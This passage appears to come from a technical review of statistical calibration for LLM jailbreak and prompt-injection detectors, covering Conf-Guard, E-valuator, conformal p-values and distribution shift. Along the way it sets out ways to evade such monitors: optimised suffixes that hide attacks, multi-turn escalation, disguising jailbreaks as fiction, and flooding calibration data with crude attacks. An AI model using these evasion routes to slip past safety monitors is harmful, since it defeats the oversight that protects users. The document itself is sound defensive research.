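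Lu and colleagues include anomaly detection among their applications, with the null hypothesis that nothing unusual is happening. The guarantee therefore covers false alarms, and each confirmed anomaly allows the detector to raise more alarms.

The guarantees above limit an average over many possible streams, but an operator has only one stream and may want a certificate for it that holds at every moment simultaneously. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses feedback to address this for a language model that a single organisation has trained on tasks with checkable answers. The method limits errors in the outputs the model releases, whereas a detector limits attacks among the inputs.

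Huo and colleagues' II-COS requires labelled cases in advance, drawn from the same distribution as the stream. It uses them to estimate the chance that a new case lies outside a target region. With "benign" as the target region, II-COS bounds the FAR. The defender needs past traffic with both benign inputs and attacks, in the same proportions as in future traffic. II-COS doesn't update its estimates from the stream, so the start of the stream is no harder than the rest, but it also can't detect that attacks have become more common. The bound is exact if the probabilities are known and asymptotic if the defender has to estimate them.

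II-COS can also weight errors by how harmful they are. An operator might count an attack on an agent that can run programs as five times as harmful as one on a plain chatbot. A prompt to the agent with a 3% chance of being malicious would then use as much of the budget as a chatbot prompt with a 15% chance. The bound would apply to the average harm per accepted input instead of the FAR.

| Method | Null hypothesis | Rate bounded | Labels needed |
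|---|---|---|---|
| *OSCS* | Input is malicious | FAR, asymptotically | No attack examples |
| II-COS, with "benign" as target | Input is malicious | FAR, asymptotically | Past traffic of both kinds |
| LOND or g-LOND, calibrated on attacks | Input is malicious | FAR | Known attacks |
| GAIF, calibrated on attacks | Input is malicious | Marginal version of the FAR | Known attacks, and labels after decisions |
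| LOND, g-LOND or GAIF, calibrated on benign inputs | Input is benign | False alarms among alarms | Benign inputs, and for GAIF labels after decisions |

### Reusing screened inputs for calibration

A detector in use sees far more inputs than any calibration set contains, but adding them to the set can invalidate a guarantee even when the data are exchangeable. Sale and Ramdas (2025) show this in *Online Selective Conformal Inference*. They study procedures that select some cases from a stream and report a prediction interval, a range that should contain the unknown value, for each selected case. They found that most of the published ways to choose calibration data for these intervals do not guarantee the stated error rate.

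One of their simulations shows the mechanism. Each case has a value between 0 and 2, and cases with higher values are noisier. The rule selects early cases only if their values are below a limit, and it selects the final case only if it has already selected more than 16 earlier cases. When the final case is selected, the earlier values were probably low and therefore less noisy. The final case is a typical one, so an interval based on the earlier cases tends to be too narrow for it. Over a million runs with a target error rate of 40%, the only existing strategy that met the target was calibrating on data collected before the stream began.

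CAP's strategy was among those that failed, and Sale and Ramdas found that its published proof is wrong. CAP reuses an earlier case only if the selection rule at that time would have treated the new case the same way. Sale and Ramdas instead require every past version of the rule to treat the two cases the same way. This restores the guarantee but can leave almost no calibration data, and about 18% of the intervals in the simulation were infinitely wide. The journal version of *CAP* (Bao, Huo and colleagues, 2025) appeared four months after the critique but was last revised seven months before it.

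The critique is about prediction intervals, but conformal p-values also assume exchangeability. An operator might calibrate on known attacks collected from prompts the detector has blocked. If the detector catches 80% of attacks, the collection contains none of the 20% that score lowest. A rule meant to accept 5% of attacks would then accept all of that 20% and 5% of the other 80%, so it would miss 24% of attacks.

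Recalibrating on accepted inputs causes the opposite problem. Even if no attacks get through, the accepted inputs lack the highest-scoring 5% of benign ones. A new threshold set to reject 5% of the accepted inputs would reject 9.75% of all benign inputs, and recalibrating again in the same way would raise that to 14.3%.

The safest choice is a calibration set collected before the detector started making decisions. To add newer data, an operator can divert a random sample of incoming inputs before the detector scores them, have reviewers label the sample, and keep it out of the running budget. The stricter matching rule of Sale and Ramdas is not a substitute, because their proof covers selection rules that depend on the past only through earlier decisions, and a running budget also depends on earlier scores.

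## Stopping a conversation in time with a threshold set on known attacks

In many jailbreaks, the user starts with harmless questions and works towards the forbidden one over the course of a conversation. A detector therefore has to check again after every turn, and each check can raise a false alarm. If each check has a 1% chance of rejecting a benign turn and the checks are independent, a benign conversation of 20 turns has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of at least one false alarm. At 100 turns the chance is 63%.

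If a user's scores barely change from turn to turn, the checks are not independent and the chance stays close to 1%. The chance can't exceed 20% over 20 turns, however the checks depend on each other, because the chances for each turn at most add up. A team could therefore test each turn at 0.05% to keep the total at or below 1%. That would require at least 1,999 benign calibration inputs, and the 1% limit would no longer be guaranteed from the 21st turn.

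### Calibrating on complete conversations

A detector with a fixed threshold raises a false alarm in a benign conversation exactly when the conversation's highest score crosses the threshold. A team can therefore set the threshold using only the highest score from each complete benign conversation it collects. The rank argument behind split conformal calibration then applies to whole conversations, regardless of how the turns within each one depend on each other, and 99 conversations are enough for a marginal bound of 1% on the probability of a false alarm in a new benign conversation.

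Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, do this for AI agents, halting those that seem unlikely to complete their task. They choose the threshold with order statistics, so their bound holds with high probability over calibration sets. (They abbreviate "false alarm rate" as FAR, but it is a false rejection rate in the terms used here.)

The calibration conversations need the same mix of lengths as future ones. Suppose a team calibrates on five-turn conversations with a target false alarm rate of 5% per conversation, and turns are independent. If users start having 20-turn conversations, the rate rises to 18.5%.

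### Evidence that can be checked at any time

A sequential test avoids the dependence on length. It keeps a running measure of the evidence against the null hypothesis, here that the conversation is benign. The measure *M*ₜ starts at 1 and is never negative, and if the null hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 whenever one decides to stop. Statisticians call this an e-process. Ville's inequality then states that

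$$\Pr(\text{there is a turn } t \text{ with } M_t \ge 1/\alpha) \le \alpha$$

*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes Ville's inequality as an extension of Markov's inequality, which gives the same bound for a single time chosen in advance. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains it with a gambling example, in which the chance of ever doubling one's money in a series of fair bets is at most one half. The chance of ever turning 1 dollar into 20 is at most 5%.

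Suppose a classifier flags 10% of turns in benign conversations and 40% of turns in attacks, independently from turn to turn. A flag is four times as likely in an attack, so it multiplies the evidence by 4. A turn without a flag multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or 2/3. In a benign conversation the average factor is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the bets are fair. With α at 5%, the detector stops the conversation when the evidence reaches 20.

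| Turn | Flag | Factor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 4 | 4.0 |
| 2 | No | 2/3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | Yes | 4 | 10.7 |
| 4 | No | 2/3 | 7.1 |
| 5 | Yes | 4 | 28.4, halt |

This rule halts 2.4% of benign conversations and 87% of attacks within 20 turns. Halting at the first flag would stop 88% of benign conversations.

The gap between 2.4% and 5% is typical. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) notes that the 1/α threshold can be crude, and that a lower one can be used if the maximum number of checks is fixed in advance. In the example, lowering the threshold to 16 raises the false alarm rate over 20 turns to only 3.6%. If monitoring continues past the maximum, the bound may no longer hold.

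More seriously, nobody knows the true flag rates. If the classifier actually flags 15% of benign turns, the bets favour the gambler, and the rule halts 9.6% of benign conversations within 20 turns, nearly double the limit. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratios from data with a separate classifier for each step, so Ville's inequality no longer strictly applies. To fix this, they record the highest evidence each calibration run reached and use those maxima to set the threshold. The evidence process then serves only as a score, and the guarantee comes from the calibration data.

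### How Conf-Guard sets its threshold

All of these rules limit false rejections. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, limit the miss rate instead, by calibrating on attacks:

1. Collect *n* malicious conversations and label each with the turn *J* at which the model first gave a jailbroken reply.
2. Score each conversation after every turn, using everything up to and including the latest reply.
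3. For each conversation, record the highest score from turn 1 to turn *J*. Later scores don't count, because by then the user has seen the reply.
4. Set the threshold at the *k*-th lowest of these *n* numbers, where *k* is (1 − γ)(*n* + 1) rounded down and γ is the share of attacks to block.
5. In use, halt a conversation the first time its score reaches the threshold, and withhold the reply from that turn.

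Suppose an attack has scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9 over five turns, and the jailbreak comes at turn 4. The number to record is 0.7, the highest score up to that turn. If nine calibration attacks give 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95, a target of 80% gives *k* = 2, so the threshold is the second-lowest of these numbers, 0.35. This threshold would have stopped eight of the nine attacks in time.

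The theorem states that if the new attack and the calibration attacks are exchangeable, and the developer chose the scoring function independently of them, then

$$\Pr(\text{no jailbroken reply reaches the user}) \ge \gamma$$

Zhang and colleagues derive this from conformal risk control, a general method for bounding expected losses. The result also follows from the rank argument, since Conf-Guard misses a new attack only if the attack's recorded score would be among the *k* lowest of the *n* + 1 scores.

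The miss rate for attacks like those in the calibration set is therefore at most 1 − γ on average, however common attacks are. If the share of conversations that are malicious is also limited, this bounds the FAR, counted in conversations. For example, if the miss rate is 10%, the false rejection rate is 5% and 1% of conversations are attacks, the FAR is 0.11%.

Only conversations need to be exchangeable, not the turns within them, so an attacker can adapt freely during a conversation without violating the assumption. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a developer could satisfy it by hiring red teams at random from a pool. But the bound applies to each conversation separately, and an attacker who is stopped can start another. At a miss rate of 10%, an attacker who makes seven independent attempts has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once.

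The labels determine what the guarantee covers. If the model refuses throughout an attack, the conversation counts as blocked at any threshold, so γ describes the model and the detector together. On one test set, a detector let the first malicious prompt through in every attack, but only 51% of the attacks succeeded, apparently because the model refused the rest.

Labels can also be debatable. In an example from the paper, a user asks how sports fans have unsettled opposing teams, and the model mentions fireworks outside a hotel. This exchange is labeled "jailbreak", and Conf-Guard halts there, at turn 2. Most of the classifiers compared flagged the conversation only at turns 4 to 6, when the user had moved on to leaking private information and faking videos. Strict labels like this one lower the threshold and cause more false refusals, while lenient labels would make the bound easier to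 meet but let more harmful replies through.

A variant of Conf-Guard decides whether to stop the conversation before the model replies, which saves the computation needed to generate an answer. The label is then the turn containing the first malicious prompt, and the theorem bounds the chance that the model answers that prompt.

### What 15 or 416 attacks can support

The threshold can't be lower than the lowest recorded score unless the detector halts every conversation, so *k* must be at least 1 and γ can be at most *n*/(*n* + 1). With 15 attacks, Conf-Guard can guarantee a block rate of at most 93.75% without halting every conversation. A 99% guarantee needs 99 attacks, just as a 1% limit on false rejections needs 99 benign inputs.

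The guarantee is marginal. With a target of 90% and continuous scores, the Beta distribution used earlier for false rejections gives this variation between calibration sets:

| Calibration attacks | Average block rate | Range for 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 93.8% | 78% to 99.8% |
| 60 | 90.2% | 82% to 96% |
| 178 | 90.5% | 86% to 94% |
| 416 | 90.2% | 87% to 93% |

Zhang and colleagues drew 200 calibration sets of each size and found that the spread was smaller for larger sets. They also report that results with 60 attacks were very close to those with all 416, but they drew only one set of 60 for that comparison. Judging by the table, another draw could easily have fallen five points short.

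Order statistics can protect against an unlucky sample of attacks here too. With 416 attacks, setting the threshold at the 32nd-lowest score instead of the 41st gives at least 95% confidence that the block rate is 90% or more. This raises the average block rate to 92.3% but also causes more false refusals.

### Simulated attackers and human ones

Zhang and colleagues found no existing dataset with the labels they needed, so they generated conversations between language models. One model played the attacker, using 13 known strategies across ten topics, and another replied. Each labelled its own messages. Three people checked a tenth of the jailbreak conversations from three of the datasets and agreed with 95.5% of the labels.

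In two of the simulated sets, Gemini-2.5-Flash attacked Gemini-2.5-Pro, and in two others GPT-4.1 attacked GPT-5. Two more sets, called SA-WC, combine attack prompts written by human red teamers with benign conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use. In one set of each pair, the replying model follows its normal safety training. In the other, the "compliant" version, it is instructed to comply on the last turn of an attack.

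The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks in which a jailbroken reply reached the user, with thresholds set to refuse 5% of benign conversations. The last column gives the theorem's upper bound on the average success rate, which is 1 − γ at Conf-Guard's setting.

| Test set | Conf-Guard | Best single classifier | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, compliant | 12.5% | 13.0% | 14.5% |
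| GPT, compliant | 3.4% | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| SA-WC, compliant | 47.2% | 56.2% | 55.5% |
| Gemini | 10.1% | 9.6% | 26.5% |
| GPT | 3.8% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| SA-WC | 19.8% | 31.4% | 42.5% |

The 3.4% for the compliant GPT set comes from seven successful attacks out of 208, so it is consistent with a limit of 3.0%. The limits are illustrative because Zhang and colleagues found each γ by sweeping over many values, and they advise fixing γ beforehand.

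Conf-Guard's scores do better than most single classifiers because they also take into account how unusual a message is, measured by its average distance from the five most similar messages in a benign collection. On the compliant Gemini set, however, they beat WildGuard, the best classifier, by only half a percentage point.

The difference between 12.5% and 47.2% is too large to be due to chance, although the second figure comes from only 89 attacks and has a margin of error of 11 points. Human attackers are probably harder to detect, but the benign conversations also differ. A model wrote the simulated ones, following instructions to ask clear questions about a topic, whereas real users are less clear. GPT-4.1, which Zhang and colleagues also tried as a detector, refused none of the simulated benign conversations but 13.5% of those from WildChat. A threshold that refuses only 5% of benign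 conversations therefore has to be higher for real users than for simulated ones, so it misses more attacks. Even when 15% of benign conversations were refused, attacks in the compliant SA-WC set succeeded 19% of the time.

Calibrating a threshold on attacks does not limit false refusals. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports an extreme case: a threshold calibrated on CoSafe, a dataset of attacks, flagged all 120 ordinary chat sessions in a sample. A different detector, set to catch 90% of attacks in another benchmark, flagged 12% or 20% of about 1,000 sessions, depending on the version of the benchmark. A developer who guarantees a block rate still has to measure false refusals on real benign traffic.

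Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when the attacks aren't exchangeable. They calibrated on ten of the 13 strategies in the compliant Gemini set and tested on the other three: ActorAttack, Crescendo and Foot in the Door. The bound held in most cases but not all, and one of the failures was with the classifier LlamaPromptGuard-2. The theorem doesn't cover these tests, so whether the bound holds depends on how the new strategies score. Attack methods invented after deployment may differ more from the calibration attacks than these three did.

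### A single threshold against accumulated evidence

Conf-Guard reacts to the most suspicious moment in a conversation, while an evidence process can add up several mildly suspicious turns. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, ICML workshop, 2026) compares the two approaches. Its simple monitor raises an alarm the first time a score crosses one calibrated threshold. The paper tests this monitor against two versions of E-valuator, one using the 1/α threshold from Ville's inequality and the other using the threshold calibrated on maxima. All three monitors used the same scores and calibration data and were set to limit false alarms.

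Two of the tests involved harmful output. In one, Llama Guard scored conversations between Anthropic's red teamers and a model after each turn. In the other, a classifier trained for the FineHarm dataset scored its single exchanges token by token. Two more tests used mathematics problems, where an alarm should mean a wrong answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of these problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%.

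The simple monitor detected more harmful outputs than any other monitor on FineHarm, while E-valuator with the calibrated threshold detected the most on the red-team conversations. Every monitor kept false alarms within the target except E-valuator with the 1/α threshold, which exceeded targets of 5% and 10% on Mistral's answers. The choice of score mattered more than the choice of monitor. Detection was close to 100% on FineHarm but stayed below 80% on the red-team conversations, where Llama Guard had not been trained for the task.

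The simple monitor also raised its alarms earlier, after about half of a wrong solution in the mathematics tests. But Schirmer and colleagues average the delay only over the cases each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases late will look slower, even if it is just as fast on the easy ones.

Sadhuka and colleagues found the opposite in their own tests. They allowed a false alarm rate of 40% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several steps of research. E-valuator caught 78% of failing runs with 31% false alarms, while a calibrated threshold on the raw score caught 36% with 12%. Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote out each score as a probability in text, so part of the gap may come from tied scores, as with GPT-4o's ratings of emails. On mathematics problems, E-valuator also stopped failing runs sooner, after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives.

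Neither result shows which is better for jailbreaks. A developer doesn't have to choose between the guarantees, because Conf-Guard's theorem holds for any scoring function, including an evidence process trained on separate data.

Schirmer and colleagues also show how to calibrate their monitor on unsafe examples, which bounds the miss rate. Their labels apply to a whole sequence, so an alarm counts as a detection even if it comes after the harmful part. Conf-Guard needs labels that mark the turn where each jailbreak happens, which take more work to produce, but its bound counts only alarms that come in time as detections.

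### A bound that holds at every round

Conf-Guard's guarantee holds on average, while the guarantee of Conformal Selective Acting, Khosravi and Huo's method, holds for a single stream. Their main example is a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of a model's released answers to fail a rule-based check of dosages and guidelines.

The method runs an evidence process for each of 15 candidate thresholds, with the null hypothesis that answers within that threshold fail too often. Each answer that passes the check raises the evidence, and each failure lowers it. The method certifies a threshold when its evidence is high enough, and releases answers under the most permissive threshold certified so far. With a 5% allowance for error δ, the required evidence is 600, based on Ville's inequality and a correction for testing 15 thresholds. For a target failure rate of 10%, each passing answer raises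 the evidence by at most 1.2% until the first failure, so certification from scratch takes more than 500 passing answers in a row. The experiments instead started with evidence from earlier data.

With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the share of failures among released answers stays below the target plus a margin at every round simultaneously. The margin shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers released, but it contains unspecified constants, as SAFER's margin does. In 480 test streams, the failure rate never exceeded the target itself.

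If a failure were defined as an attack that the detector accepted, the same method would bound the malicious share of accepted inputs on the operator's own stream. But the method relies on a correct verdict after every round, including rounds in which it withheld the answer, because those rounds show whether a more permissive threshold would be safe. A program can check a dosage, but recognising a jailbreak usually takes a reviewer. The method can tolerate late verdicts, and reviewers can label only a random sample of rounds, but labelling a tenth of them can make certification take ten times as long. If reviewers label only accepted inputs, the bound still holds, but the threshold can never become more permissive.

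The proof also requires a certified threshold to stay safe. The basic version never withdraws a certificate, so an attacker could wait for one and then send attacks that score just within the threshold. Another version restarts at fixed intervals, and each restart uses up 100 to 400 rounds. Khosravi and Huo tested 16 settings with the data reordered to make conditions change. The method never exceeded its target, but in nine of the settings it released nothing.

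## When benign traffic differs from the calibration data

A limit on false rejections holds only for benign inputs that are exchangeable with the calibration set. Suppose 90% of a team's calibration prompts are ordinary questions and 10% are requests for fiction, such as a scene for a crime novel. At the chosen threshold, the detector rejects 2% of the questions and 32% of the fiction requests, which averages out to the 5% target. After launch, 40% of benign prompts ask for fiction. The rejection rate for each kind of prompt is unchanged, but the overall false rejection rate is now 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 32%, or 14%. A larger calibration set from the same source would not have prevented this increase.

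Those numbers are invented, but real detectors can also flag benign fiction. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026), a safety classifier scored 62% of benign creative-writing prompts as unsafe.

### Curated prompts and real users

Tehabsim and colleagues measured how well thresholds set on curated prompts work on real ones. They tested four detectors that use a model's activations or gradients, on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of stored examples, layer by layer. GradSafe makes a similar comparison using gradients, which describe how training on the prompt would change the model's weights. HiddenDetect checks the activations for signs of refusal, and the linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. A fifth detector uses only perplexity, a measure of how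 improbable the text is.

They set each detector's threshold to reject 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then tested the detectors on 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts. The table shows the share that each detector rejected.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
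| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

On WildChat, the rate was above 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations.

A threshold based on 200 prompts is imprecise, so some of these rates could be due to chance. However, if Dolly and ToxicChat prompts were exchangeable, a measured rate would exceed about 9% only one time in twenty. Sixteen of the 20 rates in the table exceed that level, and most cases remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly set, it rejected fewer real prompts than it did with the Dolly threshold, so the number of calibration prompts doesn't explain the gap. Obvious attacks mislabelled as benign don't explain it either,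 since removing WildChat prompts with explicit jailbreak markers made little difference.

Part of the gap for MTK and the probe arises because 300 of their 800 benign reference examples come from Dolly, so new Dolly prompts are unusually similar to the reference examples and score low. But GradSafe and the perplexity detector, which don't use Dolly as a reference, also exceeded 5% on all four models.

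Different detectors flag different benign text. Azov and colleagues found that most of SALLIE's false rejections on Gemma-3 came from two sources, one of which was Dolly.

Prompt-injection detectors have the same problem. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set three of them to reject 1% of benign prompts in one public dataset. They rejected 40%, 15% and 3% of benign emails and tables, and 46%, 19% and 13% of harmless prompts containing words typical of injections. The harmless prompts are deliberately difficult, as were those on which Punjabi found high rejection rates, but an assistant would handle documents like the emails and tables every day.

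### Detection after recalibration

Calibrating on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts instead lowered MTK's false rejection rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But its detection rate, averaged over the twelve jailbreak families, also fell, from 96.5% to 57% on Llama-2 and from 93% to 74% on Llama-3. The higher detection rates had depended on rejecting 24% of real users' benign prompts on Llama-2 and 12% on Llama-3.

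The averages hide large differences between attack families. For SAA, which combines a fixed template with an optimised suffix, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 on Llama-2 but caught only 11.4% of attacks. On Llama-3, its AUROC for SAA was 0.918, but it caught only 0.2%. MTK also caught only 3% of requests translated into Zulu on Llama-2, despite an AUROC of 0.90. Across the four internal detectors and four models, 11 of the 16 detector-model pairs had at least one sizeable family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a detection rate below 20%.

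The published SAA prompts all make the same request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 new ones with different requests. MTK caught 11% of these on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. Without the suffix, it caught 94% on Llama-2 and 97% on Llama-3. Attackers developed the suffix to defeat the model's refusals, but it also hides the attack from MTK, even though nobody optimised it to do so.

A slightly lower threshold would have caught every SAA prompt on Llama-2. Detection rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false rejection rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. In a test with 500 of each, this means that 11 benign prompts and 443 attacks scored between the two thresholds. The attacks are nearly identical, so their scores are close together. They all score higher than at least 92.4% of benign prompts, which is enough for an AUROC above 0.92, but most are just below the 5% threshold.

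Small calibration sets make a detection rate like this one unpredictable. With 200 real-user prompts and a 5% target, there is about a 6% chance that the threshold rejects at least 7.6% of benign prompts. A team with such a threshold would report that the detector catches every SAA attack, while another team would report that the same detector misses most of them.

At a target of 1%, the best internal detector, the linear probe on Llama-3, caught 41.6% of attacks on average, although mean AUROCs were as high as 0.962. MTK caught between 12.5% and 37%, depending on the model. These were published attacks that nobody had adapted to the detectors.

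The perplexity detector caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models at the 1% target, because an optimised suffix is very improbable text. Its average detection rate over all families was only 9% to 17%, since most jailbreaks are fluent. An operator could run it alongside an internal detector, with a 0.5% target for each to keep the total at or below 1%.

### Changing the reference examples

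MTK's results also depend on which examples it stores. At each layer, it ranks its 1,600 examples, half of them malicious, by how close they are to the new prompt. It then averages the ranks of the *k* nearest benign ones:

$$r = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j$$

Here *m*ⱼ is the number of malicious examples that are closer than the *j*-th nearest benign one. The average rank is 2 if the three nearest examples are all benign, and 7 if the three nearest benign examples come fourth, seventh and tenth. MTK flags prompts whose sequence of ranks across the layers is unusual. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), which introduced MTK, assumes that jailbreaks produce different sequences from benign prompts.

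On three of the four models, SAA prompts have fewer malicious examples nearby than benign prompts do. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore replaced 200 malicious examples with SAA-style prompts that did not appear in the test, and recalibrated to 5%. The table gives detection rates before and after the change.

| Model | SAA, before | SAA, after | Other families, before | Other families, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
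| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

A control that used ordinary malicious prompts instead left SAA detection close to zero on Llama-3 and Vicuna. Adding examples of a newly discovered attack can therefore improve detection of that attack, but it lowered detection of the other eleven families on every model, and on Mistral it made every result worse. The limit on false rejections still holds after such a change if the team recalibrates.

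Even a random redraw of the examples can change the detection rate, which ranged from 0% to 100% for the same SAA prompts on Mistral. Of all the random seeds tested, those that come with MTK's code gave the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on Llama-2, so results from those seeds alone are probably optimistic.

### Recent traffic, separate groups or weights

Calibrating on recent benign prompts from the service itself is the most direct remedy for a mismatch. If those aren't available, public collections of real prompts are better than curated instructions. Thresholds carried over between ToxicChat and WildChat more reliably than from Dolly to either, though not exactly. A single threshold still limits only the average rejection rate across benign prompts. In the fiction example, a recalibrated detector would reject 5% of benign prompts overall, but most of the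 rejected prompts would probably still be requests for fiction.

A team can instead set a separate threshold for each group of users, ranking a new input only against calibration inputs from the same group. The rank argument then holds within each group, and the bound no longer depends on how many prompts each group sends. This requires more data, because a 1% target needs at least 99 calibration inputs per group. Attackers also shouldn't be able to choose their group by rewording a prompt. If fiction had its own threshold, it would be higher than the one for questions, so an attacker could present a jailbreak as a short story to be judged by the higher threshold. Grouping by application or account type is safer.

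If the team knows how the mix has changed, it can keep the old calibration set and weight it. Each input's weight, *w*, is its frequency in current benign traffic divided by its frequency in the calibration set. With the sign changed so that high scores are suspicious, the p-value in *ConfHit* (2026) is

$$p_w = \frac{w_{n+1} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathbb{1}\{s_i \ge s\}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} w_i}$$

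where *w*ₙ₊₁ and *s* are the weight and score of the new input. In the example, fiction requests went from 10% to 40% of prompts, so their weight is 4, and questions have a weight of 0.6/0.9, or 2/3. Suppose the calibration set has 1,000 prompts, and 10 questions and 20 fiction requests score at least as high as a new fiction request. Its unweighted p-value is 31/1,001, or 3.1%, and the detector rejects it at a 5% target. The weighted p-value is (4 + 6.7 + 80)/1,004, or 9%, and the detector accepts it.

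In *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, Jin and Candès (2023) prove that the bound on false rejections holds if the weights are correct. They have in mind cases where the weights are known, such as when a team deliberately oversampled some users for the calibration set. They also show that weighting can break the usual proof for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, and provide an alternative to use when selecting in batches.

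*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that weighting requires the two distributions to overlap, and that calibration becomes unstable when a few inputs have large weights. A common diagnostic is the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², which is 500 for the 1,000 prompts above. If only 1% of the calibration prompts had been fiction, each fiction prompt would have a weight of 40 and the effective sample size would be 61. The smallest possible p-value for a fiction request would then be 40/1,040, or 3.8%, so a detector with a 1% target could never reject one. *Beyond Validity* (2026) cautions that effective sample size is only a diagnostic, because two calibration sets with the same value can have their largest weights at different scores.

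Estimating unknown weights is riskier still. Leong trained a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from new ones and derived the weights from its output. For three of four safety classifiers, the trained classifier separated the two sets perfectly, so every calibration input got the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights correct almost nothing, but the effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which looks reassuring. The separation was perfect partly because a classifier can separate almost any two small samples when the embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. With one model's embeddings, the trained classifier reached 94% accuracy on its own training data even when both sets were random halves of the same benign data.

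Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions beforehand made the weights vary again, and the method's results improved. But that test used benign calibration inputs and harmful new inputs, so it doesn't show that estimated weights would correct a shift from one kind of benign traffic to another.

### Attacks in the calibration data

Recent traffic has a drawback that curated prompts lack, which is that it may contain attacks. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, work out the effect on false rejections. If *n*₀ calibration inputs are benign and *n*₁ are unnoticed attacks, then

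$$\Pr(\text{false rejection}) \le \alpha - \frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\,(1-\alpha-F)$$

where *F* is the expected share of those attacks that score at or below the threshold. With 950 benign inputs, 50 attacks and a 5% target, the limit is 5.3% in the worst case, when all the attacks have low scores. If they all score above the threshold, the limit is practically zero. Unnoticed attacks therefore do little harm to the bound on false rejections, and usually make the detector reject fewer benign inputs than intended.

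Overlooked attacks in the calibration data raise the miss rate, as in the earlier example with 20 of them. Suppose that benign and malicious scores follow normal distributions whose means are two standard deviations apart. With clean calibration data, the detector misses 36% of attacks at a 5% target and 63% at a 1% target. If attacks make up 5% of a large calibration set, these miss rates rise to 48% and 83%. An attacker can cause this deliberately by flooding the service with crude attacks while the team is collecting calibration data, which lets subtler attacks through later.

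In tests on six image datasets with a target false rejection rate of 1%, Bashari and colleagues found that clean calibration data would have allowed 17% more detections than data with 1% contamination, and 96% more than data with 5% contamination. Deleting the highest scores without checking them also removes some that belong to benign inputs, which raises the false rejection rate. When they deleted the top 5% of scores from data with 5% contamination, the rate rose to 3.6%.

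A much better method is to have reviewers label only the highest-scoring calibration inputs and remove the confirmed attacks. With 50 labels, this recovered nearly all the lost detections at 1% contamination and most at 5%, and false rejections stayed at about 1% or below. Labelling 50 inputs at random and calibrating on the benign ones would not work, because 50 are too few for a 1% target. The proof for the selective method holds only if the number of labels is at most α(*n* + 1), so 50 labels at a 1% target require at least 4,999 calibration inputs.

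### Benign shifts and the FAR

A benign shift affects SAFER differently, because SAFER treats any difference between the batch and the benign calibration scores as evidence of attacks. Suppose a team calibrates it on the original mix, which is 10% fiction, then runs it on a batch with 40% fiction and no attacks. The table divides the scores into three ranges. The lowest range, which holds a tenth of the calibration scores, is reserved for benign inputs.

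| Range of scores | Calibration set | Batch | Estimated benign probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10% | 7% | 100% |
| Middle | 85% | 79% | 75% |
| Highest | 5% | 14% | 25% |

The lowest range holds 7% of the batch instead of the expected 10%, so SAFER estimates that only 70% of the batch is benign. It treats the other 30% as attacks, although the batch contains none. With a FAR target of 10%, it can accept all the inputs in the lowest range but only a few from the middle one, about 12% of the batch in total. It rejects the remaining 88%, while a fixed threshold calibrated on the same data would reject 14%.

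Leong found the same kind of error in a monitor that raises an alarm when recent scores differ from a benign reference sample. The monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the traffic mixed benign prompts from several sources. Recalibrating on the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%.

Over-rejection occurs when benign inputs become rarer in the reserved range. If a share *b* of them fall there, and no attacks do, the estimated benign share is on average

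$$\pi_0\,\frac{b}{1-\lambda}$$

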